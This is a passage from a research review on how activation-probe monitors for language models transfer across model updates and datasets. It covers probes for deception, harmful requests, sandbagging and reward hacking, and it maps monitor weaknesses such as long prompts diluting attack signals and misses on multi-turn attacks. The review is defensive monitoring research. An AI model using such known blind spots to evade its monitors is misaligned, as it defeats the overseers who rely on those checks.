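where d is the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose an update shrinks d by 20% for two monitors. A monitor that starts at 0.993 falls to 0.975, and one that starts at 0.848 falls to 0.794. Only the second counts as a drop of at least 0.05. By this rough conversion, the median changes in the table amount to losing 31% of the separation for personal information, 12% for harmful requests and for high-stakes situations, and 8% for "refusal-compliance". So privacy probes are still the most fragile, but the other three are much closer together than the drop rates suggest.

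This stability may not hold generally either. Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest and Qwen2.5-7B, and their ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 8.1 points after the model was fine-tuned on only a few hundred refusal examples.

All four main monitors take the prompt as input. In 12 additional tests, Duan found that probes on the model's response lost 8.2 points, while probes on the prompt lost 3.0. Deception probes usually take the response as input, so they may also lose more, though the benchmark doesn't include one.

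### Did the signal move or disappear?

Duan refitted probes in 42 of the cases, which recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The updated models' activations therefore still contained the information, but the old probes' weights no longer matched where it was.

If the signal has only moved, it may be possible to move it back without any labels. The first step is to run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, which gives pairs of activations. The next is to fit a matrix A that turns each new activation into something close to its old partner. The frozen probe then scores the converted activation:

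s = w·(A h_new) + b

Nobody has to say which prompts are harmful, because the old model's activations serve as the targets. But the developer needs to have kept that model, or its activations on the chosen prompts.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cases. In 105 the probe hadn't degraded enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. Taken literally, a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.80 would meet it without any realignment. The scores after realignment are better evidence. Harmfulness probes scored between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally, and privacy probes scored between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855. Matrices fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes perform much worse, so the improvement depended on matching each prompt's old and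 new activations.

Refitting doesn't always recover so much accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Each prompt assigned tasks to several named items, added distracting text and asked which task one item had. The probe had to identify the right answer. A frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over the training run, dropping at every checkpoint sampled. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792.

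Refitting recovered only about half of the loss. The model's accuracy on a ten-item version of the task also fell from 59% to 51%, so the information may have become harder to find. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the gap between the two probes doesn't separate rotation from loss of information. A linear probe trained on limited data can miss information that a better decoder would find. The result also comes from one training run of one model, so it shows only that Duan's near-complete recovery isn't guaranteed.

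### How a representation can rotate and a probe still work

In a simplified example, activations have only two entries, so each prompt is a point on a map. In the old model, harmful prompts cluster around a point 2 km east of the centre and harmless ones around a point 2 km west, each with a spread (standard deviation) of 1 km in every direction. The probe uses only the east–west position. Because the averages are 4 km apart, the probe's AUROC is 0.998.

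Now an update turns the whole map by 30 degrees, so that harmful prompts cluster to the north-east and harmless ones to the south-west. The averages are still 4 × cos 30° = 3.5 km apart from east to west, so the AUROC only falls to 0.993. At 60 degrees it would still be 0.92. At 90 degrees the clusters would lie due north and south of each other, so the probe couldn't separate them and the AUROC would be 0.5.

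The same 30-degree turn can badly degrade the old probe if the clusters aren't round. Suppose prompts also vary from north to south with a standard deviation of 10 km, perhaps because of their length. The old probe ignores this variation before the turn. Afterward, half of it lies along the east–west line, where it obscures the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the AUROC drops to about 0.69. A refitted probe would be as good as the old one was, and turning the map back would repair the frozen probe. The angle alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe will keep working, because it also matters what other variation moves into the probe's direction.

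Tsatsos's probes on larger models resemble the harmless case. Tsatsos trained them on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The successors were the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation (here, fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model). The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on the held-out types of XSTest prompt changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

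If rotation were the only change and the clusters were round, the probes on distilled models would have kept 82% to 86% of the available separation (the cosine of the angle). They kept 88% to 98%, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores. The evidence is weak, since it consists of four averages and the chat models showed no consistent pattern.

The rotation under distillation was not specific to the safety direction. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and they rotated by similar amounts.

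Comparing a frozen probe only with its own past score can hide how far it falls short of a refitted probe, because the updated models were slightly easier to probe. On the distilled Llama model, the frozen probe scored 0.897, close to its original 0.908, but a refitted probe scored 0.930.

### Stable rankings, moving thresholds

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained harmfulness probes and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a publicly released successor, keeping the probe and threshold fixed. Across 18 tests covering 16 updates, no AUROC changed by more than 0.006, but the false-positive rate rose or fell by at least a factor of two in 11 of the 18 tests. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, occurred when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model.

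Most of the large changes came from updates that started with a base model. Four of the tests are closer to how a deployed monitor would be used, because the old and new models are both chat models and the new one is the developer's next release.

| New release | False-positive rate, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
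| Llama-8B, 3 to 3.1 | 2.3 times | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen-7B, 2 to 2.5 | 1.0 times | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi mini, 3 to 3.5 | 1.2 times | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

On Mistral, the monitor missed far more harmful prompts after the update, yet its AUROC barely changed. This happens if the scores of harmful and harmless prompts all fall by the same amount. In most of the tests, changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores were enough to explain the new false-positive rate.

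AUROC held up surprisingly well here, given that Duan found large drops after much lighter fine-tuning. Shire and Kim also tried LoRA on a Mistral model, and by Duan's criteria none of their nine fine-tunes made the probe stale at its chosen layer, so the type of update can't fully explain the difference. Shire and Kim's probes averaged activations over the prompt, came from the layer that worked best and had 3,200 training examples, while Duan's used one token, six fixed layers and at most 700 examples. Any of these differences could matter, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

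Realignment didn't reliably fix the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of matrix, one fitted by regression and one that could only rotate or reflect the activations. The first left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and the second did so in 13 of 27. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts worked better, bringing the rate to within 2% of its target on average in each of the nine tests where they tried it. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore lost recall, however. On the Mistral update with a 15% false-positive rate, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 39.6% on the old model.

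### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

Bakker and Louizos found a way to move probes between models whose activations have nothing in common. They choose a few hundred texts as anchors and run them through each model. For every text x, they join the activations from all layers into one long vector g(x), then describe x by its angle to each anchor aᵢ:

rᵢ = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (|g(x)| |g(aᵢ)|) )

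A text can be described by its distances from 300 anchor texts in a model's activations, just as a town's position can be given by its distances from 300 other towns, however the map is turned. Each text then has 300 numbers, in the same order for every model, so a probe trained on these numbers from one model can run on another without labels from the new model.

The table gives AUROCs for some of the tasks. For the last column, the researchers chose which model's probe to use by testing the candidates on the other models they had labels for.

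| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies (BeaverTails) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies (Toxic-chat) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Right option (TruthfulQA) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Right option (MMLU) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

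These are impressive results for models trained separately, but the trivia scores may overstate how well truth probes transfer. Probes for the option a model is about to choose transfer almost perfectly. An accurate model nearly always chooses the right option, so a probe for the right option can do well just by detecting the chosen one. This would explain why transfer was worst to inaccurate models. On TruthfulQA, every probe trained on another model scored near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate of the six, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well.

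Transferred probes also failed on some new model families. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred probe for correct maths solutions scored 0.524, compared with 0.787 for a probe trained on that model. Transferred probes for unsafe replies on BeaverTails scored between 0.575 and 0.792 on three newer models, but the models wrote so few unsafe replies that these scores are very noisy.

Anchors also seemed to help with ordinary updates, but the benefit may come mostly from combining layers, which an ordinary probe can also do. After the refusal fine-tuning, anchor probes lost 0.1 to 4.2 points, compared with 4.8 to 9.8 for ordinary probes. The anchor probes combined six layers, whereas the ordinary figures are averages over six single-layer probes. Anchor probes limited to one layer did worse than ordinary ones on Qwen2.5-7B in all four comparisons.

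### Truth and refusal before and after chat training

Updates can also change how a model's representations of different kinds of truth relate to one another. Ying and colleagues trained separate probes on base models and on their chat versions. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 in the chat version of Llama-70B and 0.59 in that of Llama-8B. Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Chat training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, although the earlier doubts about which sycophantic answers are really lies apply here too.

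These probes were refitted, so old probe weights didn't cause the drop. If a developer refits a truth probe on its original training data after a model update, the probe may regain its original score on that data but still be worse than before at detecting other kinds of lie. Repeating the tests on held-out groups would reveal this loss, but refitting alone wouldn't.

The direction for plain factual truth appears more stable. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the direction separating true from false statements was very similar in base and chat models, and that they could use one model's direction to change the other's answers. Refusal directions differed more. A direction from the chat model worked on the base model, but one from the base model had only a limited effect on the chat model. That makes sense if models learn much of their refusal behaviour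 during chat training. This difference is another reason not to infer from Duan's XSTest result that real refusal probes survive updates.

### A new version and a new dataset together

A deployed monitor will often face new data and an updated model at once. Tsatsos also ran the same probes on OR-Bench, which allows a small comparison. The table gives AUROCs for the base models and their distilled successors.

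| Base model | XSTest, old model | XSTest, new model | OR-Bench, old model | OR-Bench, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.747 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.669 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.702 | 0.713 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.840 | 0.825 |

At least for ranking prompts, changing the dataset hurt probe performance much more than updating the model. The new dataset lowered performance by between 9 and 24 points on the old models, while the new model version never lowered it by more than 1.5 points on either dataset.

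Thresholds are less predictable. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, Shire and Kim's monitor flagged 1.2 times as many harmless prompts from the dataset used to set the threshold, but 2.2 times as many from XSTest. Checking the false-positive rate only on the original data would have missed most of the increase on XSTest. Bakker and Louizos also changed the model and dataset together. Their probes for unsafe replies scored 0.796 when moved from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails and 0.651 in the other direction.

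These studies cover only a few pairs of datasets. Nobody seems to have repeated a full LODO test, with many datasets, using probes trained on the old version of a model and scored on the new one. None of the studies tests a frozen deception probe on an updated model either.

Also, no published test follows one monitor through successive releases of a frontier model. The ordinary frozen probes in these studies ran on open models of at most 32 billion parameters, and nearly all the updates were a single step. Small losses could add up over several releases, as they did for the probe that declined throughout reinforcement learning. A frontier developer may also train the next model from scratch or change its size. Shire and Kim left out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the two models' activation vectors differed in length, so the old probe couldn't run on the new model.

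## Making probes transfer better, in experiments and in deployed systems

Attempts to improve transfer have had mixed results. Training on more styles of text helped Kumar's deception probes work better on new styles, but Fomin's seven remedies did almost nothing for probes that detect harmful prompts. Other researchers have changed which parts of the activations a probe can use, which instructions appear in its training data, or what text follows the prompt. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have described probes they built for their own products.

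The score after such a change is a fair estimate of how the probe will do on new data only if the held-out group did not influence the change. In several of these studies it had some influence, and the most impressive results tend to be the ones it influenced most.

### Keeping only some principal components

A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, and many of them may fit quirks of the training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether a probe transfers better with far fewer inputs. They trained the probe on Apollo Research's role-play data and tested it on sandbagging and on two sets of insider-trading responses, called Report and Confirm.

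They reduced the inputs using principal components. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Yoo and Skapars calculated the components from the role-play activations, kept the first 100, and recorded each response's position zₖ along each one. If S is the set of components the probe can use, its score is

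s = Σ wₖzₖ + b, summed over the components k in S

The weights always come from the role-play data, so the methods differ only in how they choose S.

One method was a greedy search that used labelled examples from the test dataset. It started with no components, repeatedly added the one that raised the AUROC most, and stopped when no addition raised it by more than 0.001. On average it kept between 8 and 15 components, depending on the dataset.

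The other method used a language model as a judge. For each component, the judge received the eight role-play examples with the highest positions on it and the eight with the lowest. It described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how well that difference would carry over to other settings. No component scored above 6, so Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs.

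| Probe | Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, components chosen by the judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play data, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On Confirm, the ordinary role-play probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

The greedy search comes close to a probe trained on the test dataset, but only by using that dataset's labels. Yoo and Skapars scored each probe on examples the search hadn't used, so the result isn't just overfitting to individual examples. But the search had still used other examples from the same dataset, and they describe the result as an upper bound.

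It is also weaker evidence of a shared deception signal than it seems. Suppose a probe gives equal weight to 100 independent components. On a new dataset, deceptive and honest responses differ by 0.3 standard deviations along every component, but half of these differences raise the probe's score for deceptive responses and half lower it, so they cancel and the AUROC is 0.5. Keeping only 15 of the components that raise the score gives an AUROC of 0.79, and keeping all 50 gives 0.93, even though the original weights predicted the direction of the differences no better than chance. On the sandbagging data, where the subject of a question nearly determines the label, a search could do well just by keeping components that track hazardous subjects.

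The judge used no test data, so its results are a fairer test. It closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the greedy search on Report, and 25% on sandbagging. It also beat a probe that used the 19 components with the most variation. The Report result is encouraging, but 0.662 on sandbagging is still poor, and the experiment covers one model and one training dataset. The set-up may matter as much as the choice of components. Yoo and Skapars's ordinary probe scored 0.606 on sandbagging, while the small-model probes in the earlier transfer matrix, also trained on role-play, did far worse than chance.

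### Matching the training prompt to the type of deception

Apollo's first recipe contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, which can be worded in many ways. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*) compared dozens of pairs of these instructions on Gemma-2-9B. Sixteen of the pairs each target one type of deception from an existing taxonomy, such as bluffing, evasion or concealment.

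They first trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompts, layers, training facts and tokens. In an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible sources, the prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0%.

These shares depend on which options the researchers compared. On Gemma, they tried only three of the model's 42 layers. The effects of changing layers can also cancel out across datasets. On Liars' Bench, moving from layer 20 to layer 40 fixed a reversed ranking on one dataset but created one on another. So the choice of layer can still matter on a particular dataset, even though its share is small.

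Natarajan and colleagues then tested the probes on ten deception datasets. The mean AUROCs were:

- 0.689 with the standard prompts;
- 0.721 with the single pair that did best on a validation set;
- 0.797 with the best taxonomy pair for each dataset, chosen by its score on that dataset.

The validation set consisted of 50 examples from each of three of the ten datasets. Those examples didn't count towards the final scores, but the three datasets weren't entirely unseen. Even so, the gain was only 0.032.

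The gain of 0.108 from choosing the best pair for each dataset is an upper bound, partly because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If 16 probes all had a true AUROC of 0.70 and measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score would average about 0.75. More importantly, an operator facing a new kind of deception has no labels for identifying the best probe, even if some probes really are better.

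Some of the differences do seem to be real. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 taxonomy probes on half of a dataset, that probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. So a labelled sample from a dataset helps to choose a probe for the rest of it, but this result doesn't show how to choose one for a dataset without labels.

Natarajan and colleagues addressed that problem in another experiment by fixing the type of deception in advance. For each of the 16 types, they generated a test set by telling the model to engage in that type of deception, in different words from the training prompts. The probe matched to each type beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 sets. It ranked in the top three on eight sets, compared with three expected by chance. They conclude that an operator who knows the type of deception in advance could reach the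 upper bound. But these test sets contain only instructed deception, which is the easiest kind for such probes, and many of the other probes also did very well on several of the sets.

They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build probes for those. This is sensible, but even the best-matched prompts can produce a weak probe. On questions from the MASK honesty benchmark where the model knows the facts, prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to only 0.697. Probes trained on part of the test dataset itself scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, well above the mean of 0.797 for the best-matched prompts.

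They also suggest combining several specialised probes. That would avoid having to guess the type of deception, but false alarms would add up. If 16 independent probes each flagged 1% of honest responses, together they would flag about 15%, so each would need a much stricter threshold.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Without changing the training data, David and Fomin added an instruction after the user's message for the model to start its response by stating whether the input is malicious or benign. The probe reads the model's activation at the end of this instruction. The system then discards the instruction and generates its reply as usual, so the user sees no difference. The instruction is only 29 tokens long, and the model doesn't have to process the user's message twice.

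They compared the instruction with others to find out which part of it helps. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, over nine held-out datasets of malicious prompts.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| "Read the message carefully" | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
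| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The meaningless labels A and B improved the ranking about as much as the real ones. But at a strict threshold, with a 1% false-positive rate, the real labels raised average recall from 31% to 51% on Llama and from 18% to 42% on Gemma, while A and B lowered it on Llama by 8 percentage points.

Some of the results behind these averages are very poor. With the real labels, the probe on Gemma caught 84% of AdvBench but only 4% of Mosscap's attempts to extract a password. Even the instruction to read carefully, which seems to do nothing on Llama, raised the AUROC on HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.88 and lowered it on Mosscap from 0.83 to 0.63.

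On Gemma, part of the benefit probably comes from taking every activation after the same words. Without added text, the directions that separated malicious from benign prompts in different datasets were nearly perpendicular, and a direction from the other datasets had an AUROC of 0.74 on a new one. With any of the added texts, the AUROC rose to about 0.93. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens saw something similar when they ended all their conversations with the same phrase.

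David and Fomin used leave-one-dataset-out testing, so the held-out dataset never affected the probe's weights. However, they compared the instructions on the same nine datasets, which could slightly inflate the best instruction's score. This matters little for the main finding, because they also tested four kinds of probe that combine all the tokens, and the average score over five added texts beat the score with no added text in 22 of 24 comparisons. But the best wording differed between kinds of probe, so anyone who picks a wording separately for each kind should choose it on one group of datasets and test it on new ones.

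### Collecting a few examples from the new group

An operator who discovers a new kind of attack may have only a handful of examples of it but a huge number of harmless ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* tests how to train a probe on such data. With 1 to 10 positive examples, using hundreds or thousands of negatives instead of an equal number raised AUROC by about 0.05 on both spam emails and the MASK honesty benchmark, averaged over the five best probes. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage nearly disappeared.

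A language model can also write extra training examples. On the spam task, doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as collecting twice as many real ones. Generating ten or twenty times as many made most probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated emails.

These gains are on new examples from the same dataset, so they don't show better transfer. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 3 points. The researchers trained each probe from scratch, so it is unknown how much a few examples of a new attack would improve an existing probe, or whether adding them would make it worse on older attacks.

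Adapting a monitor with labels from a new group is legitimate if the aim is to monitor that group, but testing how the adapted monitor handles new kinds of data requires another held-out group.

### Probes for very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations for short prompts, then tested them on much longer ones, which surround a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens.

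A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens fails because the many code tokens outweigh the few attack tokens. Suppose each token of a 50-token attack scores +10 and each token of harmless code scores −1. The average is 4.5 with 50 tokens of code, but −0.999 with 900,000, almost the same as the −1 for code alone.

An attention probe learns to give more weight to relevant tokens:

s = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ)

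Here yⱼ is the transformed activation at token j, q determines the token's weight, and v determines its score. The weighting helps, but not enough, because even if every attack token had 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the 50 attack tokens in the example would carry less than 1% of the total weight.

One new design, MultiMax, takes the highest token score instead of an average. It uses several vectors v, finds the highest token score for each, and adds up those scores. Harmless tokens no longer dilute the attack's score, but a longer prompt has more chances to raise a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, a 100-token prompt would have a 0.01% chance of raising a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt would have a 59% chance. Another design reduces this risk by calculating an attention-weighted average in every window of ten consecutive tokens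 and taking the highest average, so that a single high-scoring token has less effect.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies a program and keeps the versions that score best, to search for probe designs. It tried about 2,500 and arrived at ones similar to MultiMax. The table compares some of the probes with Gemini itself, prompted to classify the same requests.

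| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks hidden in stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
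| Ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The window design and AlphaEvolve's design largely solve the length problem without long training prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data also works, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

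Neither solution helps much on the other groups. Every probe in the table misses more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and gradually becomes malicious. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad transfer requires diverse training data as well as a good design. Their training set had 3,175 examples, only 41 of them multi-turn attacks, so adding more of these might help.

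A random split wouldn't have revealed the problem with long inputs. On 12 public datasets where training and test examples came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe scored at or near the top, slightly ahead of the window design, so anyone choosing between the two from those results would have picked the probe that missed 88% of long attacks.

Kramár and colleagues excluded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks from the test set because each contained a request that also appeared in the short training data. They set the thresholds on validation data that, like the training data, differed in kind from the test data.

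Even so, long prompts influenced the designs. The researchers developed the new designs because older ones failed on long inputs. AlphaEvolve's search used validation scores on long attacks, and the researchers singled out the window design after comparing test results. The results are therefore good evidence that these designs fix a known problem, but not that they will handle an unexpected one.

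### Passing doubtful prompts to a language model

Running a language model on every prompt is expensive, so Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade. It passes prompts whose probe score is below one threshold, flags those above a second, higher threshold, and sends the rest to a language model to classify. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than the probe or Flash alone. However, the researchers drew the curves of cost against error using the test data, and the error bars overlap widely.

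A cascade helps with a new kind of attack only if the probe's score falls in the middle band, where prompts are sent on to the language model. In a long prompt, the linear probe's averaging can dilute the signal from an attack until the prompt scores like ordinary code, and the cascade then doesn't send it on. An operator can widen the middle band so that more prompts reach the language model, but has to know that the probe is missing attacks.

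Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that monitors every exchange while Claude is responding. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. The probe uses activations from all layers and smooths its score over neighbouring tokens, so a single high-scoring token is unlikely to stop a harmless response.

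In an earlier test on Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people recruited to get around the safeguards. The classifiers had not been trained on any exchanges from these red-teamers. The test therefore held out whole groups, with each attacker as a group, so a probe could not succeed by learning one person's habits. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe when its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

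This is a strong result, though the red-teamers all sought the same kinds of dangerous information and may have shared techniques. The researchers also used these exchanges to choose the weights for combining the probe and the classifier. Equal weights did almost as well as the best ones, so this choice can't have inflated the combined score much.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both also tested their systems against attackers who adapt to the defence, which no fixed dataset can do.

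### What developers publish about held-out groups and live traffic

AI agents sometimes get a high score on a task without doing what its designers intended, for example by finding the answer key. This is called reward hacking. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes probes for it in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). The company found a direction for reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples. It reports that its probes "generalize well beyond the data they were trained on" and catch some cases that a language model misses when monitoring the agent's written reasoning.

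To help show that the direction represents cheating in general, Goodfire looked for internet text that activates it strongly. One passage describes computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another describes an AI system that hid information in its images to cheat at a task. These passages are very different from the training examples, so they are good evidence that the direction isn't specific to code, but they don't show how often a monitor would make mistakes.

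Error rates for reward hacking are also easy to misread because the behaviour is so common. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. At the top of that range, a monitor that flagged every run would be right 96% of the time, so judging a monitor also requires its false-positive rate on honest runs.

Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. They used shadow mode, which means they recorded the system's decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that running the system on Claude Opus 4.0's traffic would add roughly 1% to computation.

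The 0.05% is an average over all traffic, and false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did, which gives some reason to expect the rate to differ by subject. If biology and chemistry questions made up 1% of queries and received all the flags, 5% of them would be refused. Their deployment results don't break down the rate by subject, language or conversation length.

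A flag rate also doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed. Anthropic's summary describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates are nearly the same if almost all traffic is harmless, but neither measures recall. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but their published error rates come from test datasets, not from those deployed probes.

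Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some of these figures, since a list of the groups where a monitor does worst would help attackers. They may also not know how many attacks their monitors miss. If one in every 100,000 unflagged exchanges were a missed attack, a random audit of 10,000 unflagged exchanges would have about a 10% chance of finding any.

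## How much transfer to require before trusting a monitor

Researchers haven't agreed on how well a probe must transfer before anyone relies on it, partly because they have different uses in mind. A probe that catches 70% of the lies in unseen datasets could be a useful extra check on a model, but a poor basis for claiming that the model is honest.

### Two hopes for lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one of many tools for auditing a model. It can be useful for this even if it detects something that only correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that a detector will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a particular goal.

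The main argument for settling for the weak hope is that developers ultimately want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. A model could also have a harmful goal without being aware of it. Its denials would then be honest, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't reveal the goal. Cooney and colleagues focus on the strong hope anyway, because the most dangerous plans may require a model to be aware of its goal across many separate conversations. A single harmful action might be a mistake that won't recur, but evidence that the model also held a harmful goal is a reason to expect more harmful actions.

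Under the weak hope, a detector passes if auditors find more with it than without it, which isn't a high bar. On models trained to keep secrets, two kinds of probe had AUROCs of about 0.75. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves with the same spread, and lies are rare, the top-scoring 1% of answers would contain about 8.5% of the lies. Auditors with time to read only 1% of the answers would then find over eight times as many lies as by picking at random.

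The strong hope requires much more. Suppose auditors think there is a probability p that a model has a hidden goal. They ask the model, it denies having one, and the probe doesn't flag the denial. If the probe misses a lie with probability m and flags an honest denial with probability f, the probability of a hidden goal is now

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If p is 50% and f is 1%, the result is below 5% only if m is about 5% or less. If other evidence has already lowered p to 10%, m can be as high as 47%. A mediocre detector can therefore support a strong claim if other evidence has already made p low.

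But m has to be the miss rate for this model's lie, which may be unlike any in the test data. By the earlier counting argument, a probe that passed on all 17 datasets could still fail on about one new dataset in six. If failing means missing every lie, m could be 17%, and the auditors' 50% would fall only to 14%. Asking the model again wouldn't help much, because a probe that misses one denial will probably miss the next.

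Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is "well out of reach" for current methods. Their best probe on GLM 5.1, a large open model, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91, even on lies that the prompt had induced. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Apollo Research reported that its probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate, but called this performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". It made that judgement before anyone had found the error in the threshold.

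### Rare lies and false alarms

Even a probe that transfers well can produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare. The table assumes a million responses, 100 of them deceptive.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Lies caught | False alarms | Lies among flagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| 73% | 5% | 73 | 49,995 | 1 in 686 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

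The error rates in the first row are close to what Apollo Research reported. The second row combines the corrected recall of 73% with a false-positive rate of 5%, which is plausible because Shire and Kim saw a rate rise from 1% to 15% after a model update. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.01%, a hundred times lower than the 1% that researchers often use. This problem doesn't show up in test sets with equal numbers of lies and honest responses. With the error rates in the first row, 99% of the flags in such a test would be correct.

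Whether 9,999 false alarms are too many depends on what a flag triggers. If a person spends five minutes on each, reviewing them all takes 833 hours. If the system blocks flagged responses, one honest response in 100 never reaches the user. If a flag only sends the response to a better classifier, the false alarms may have a negligible effect.

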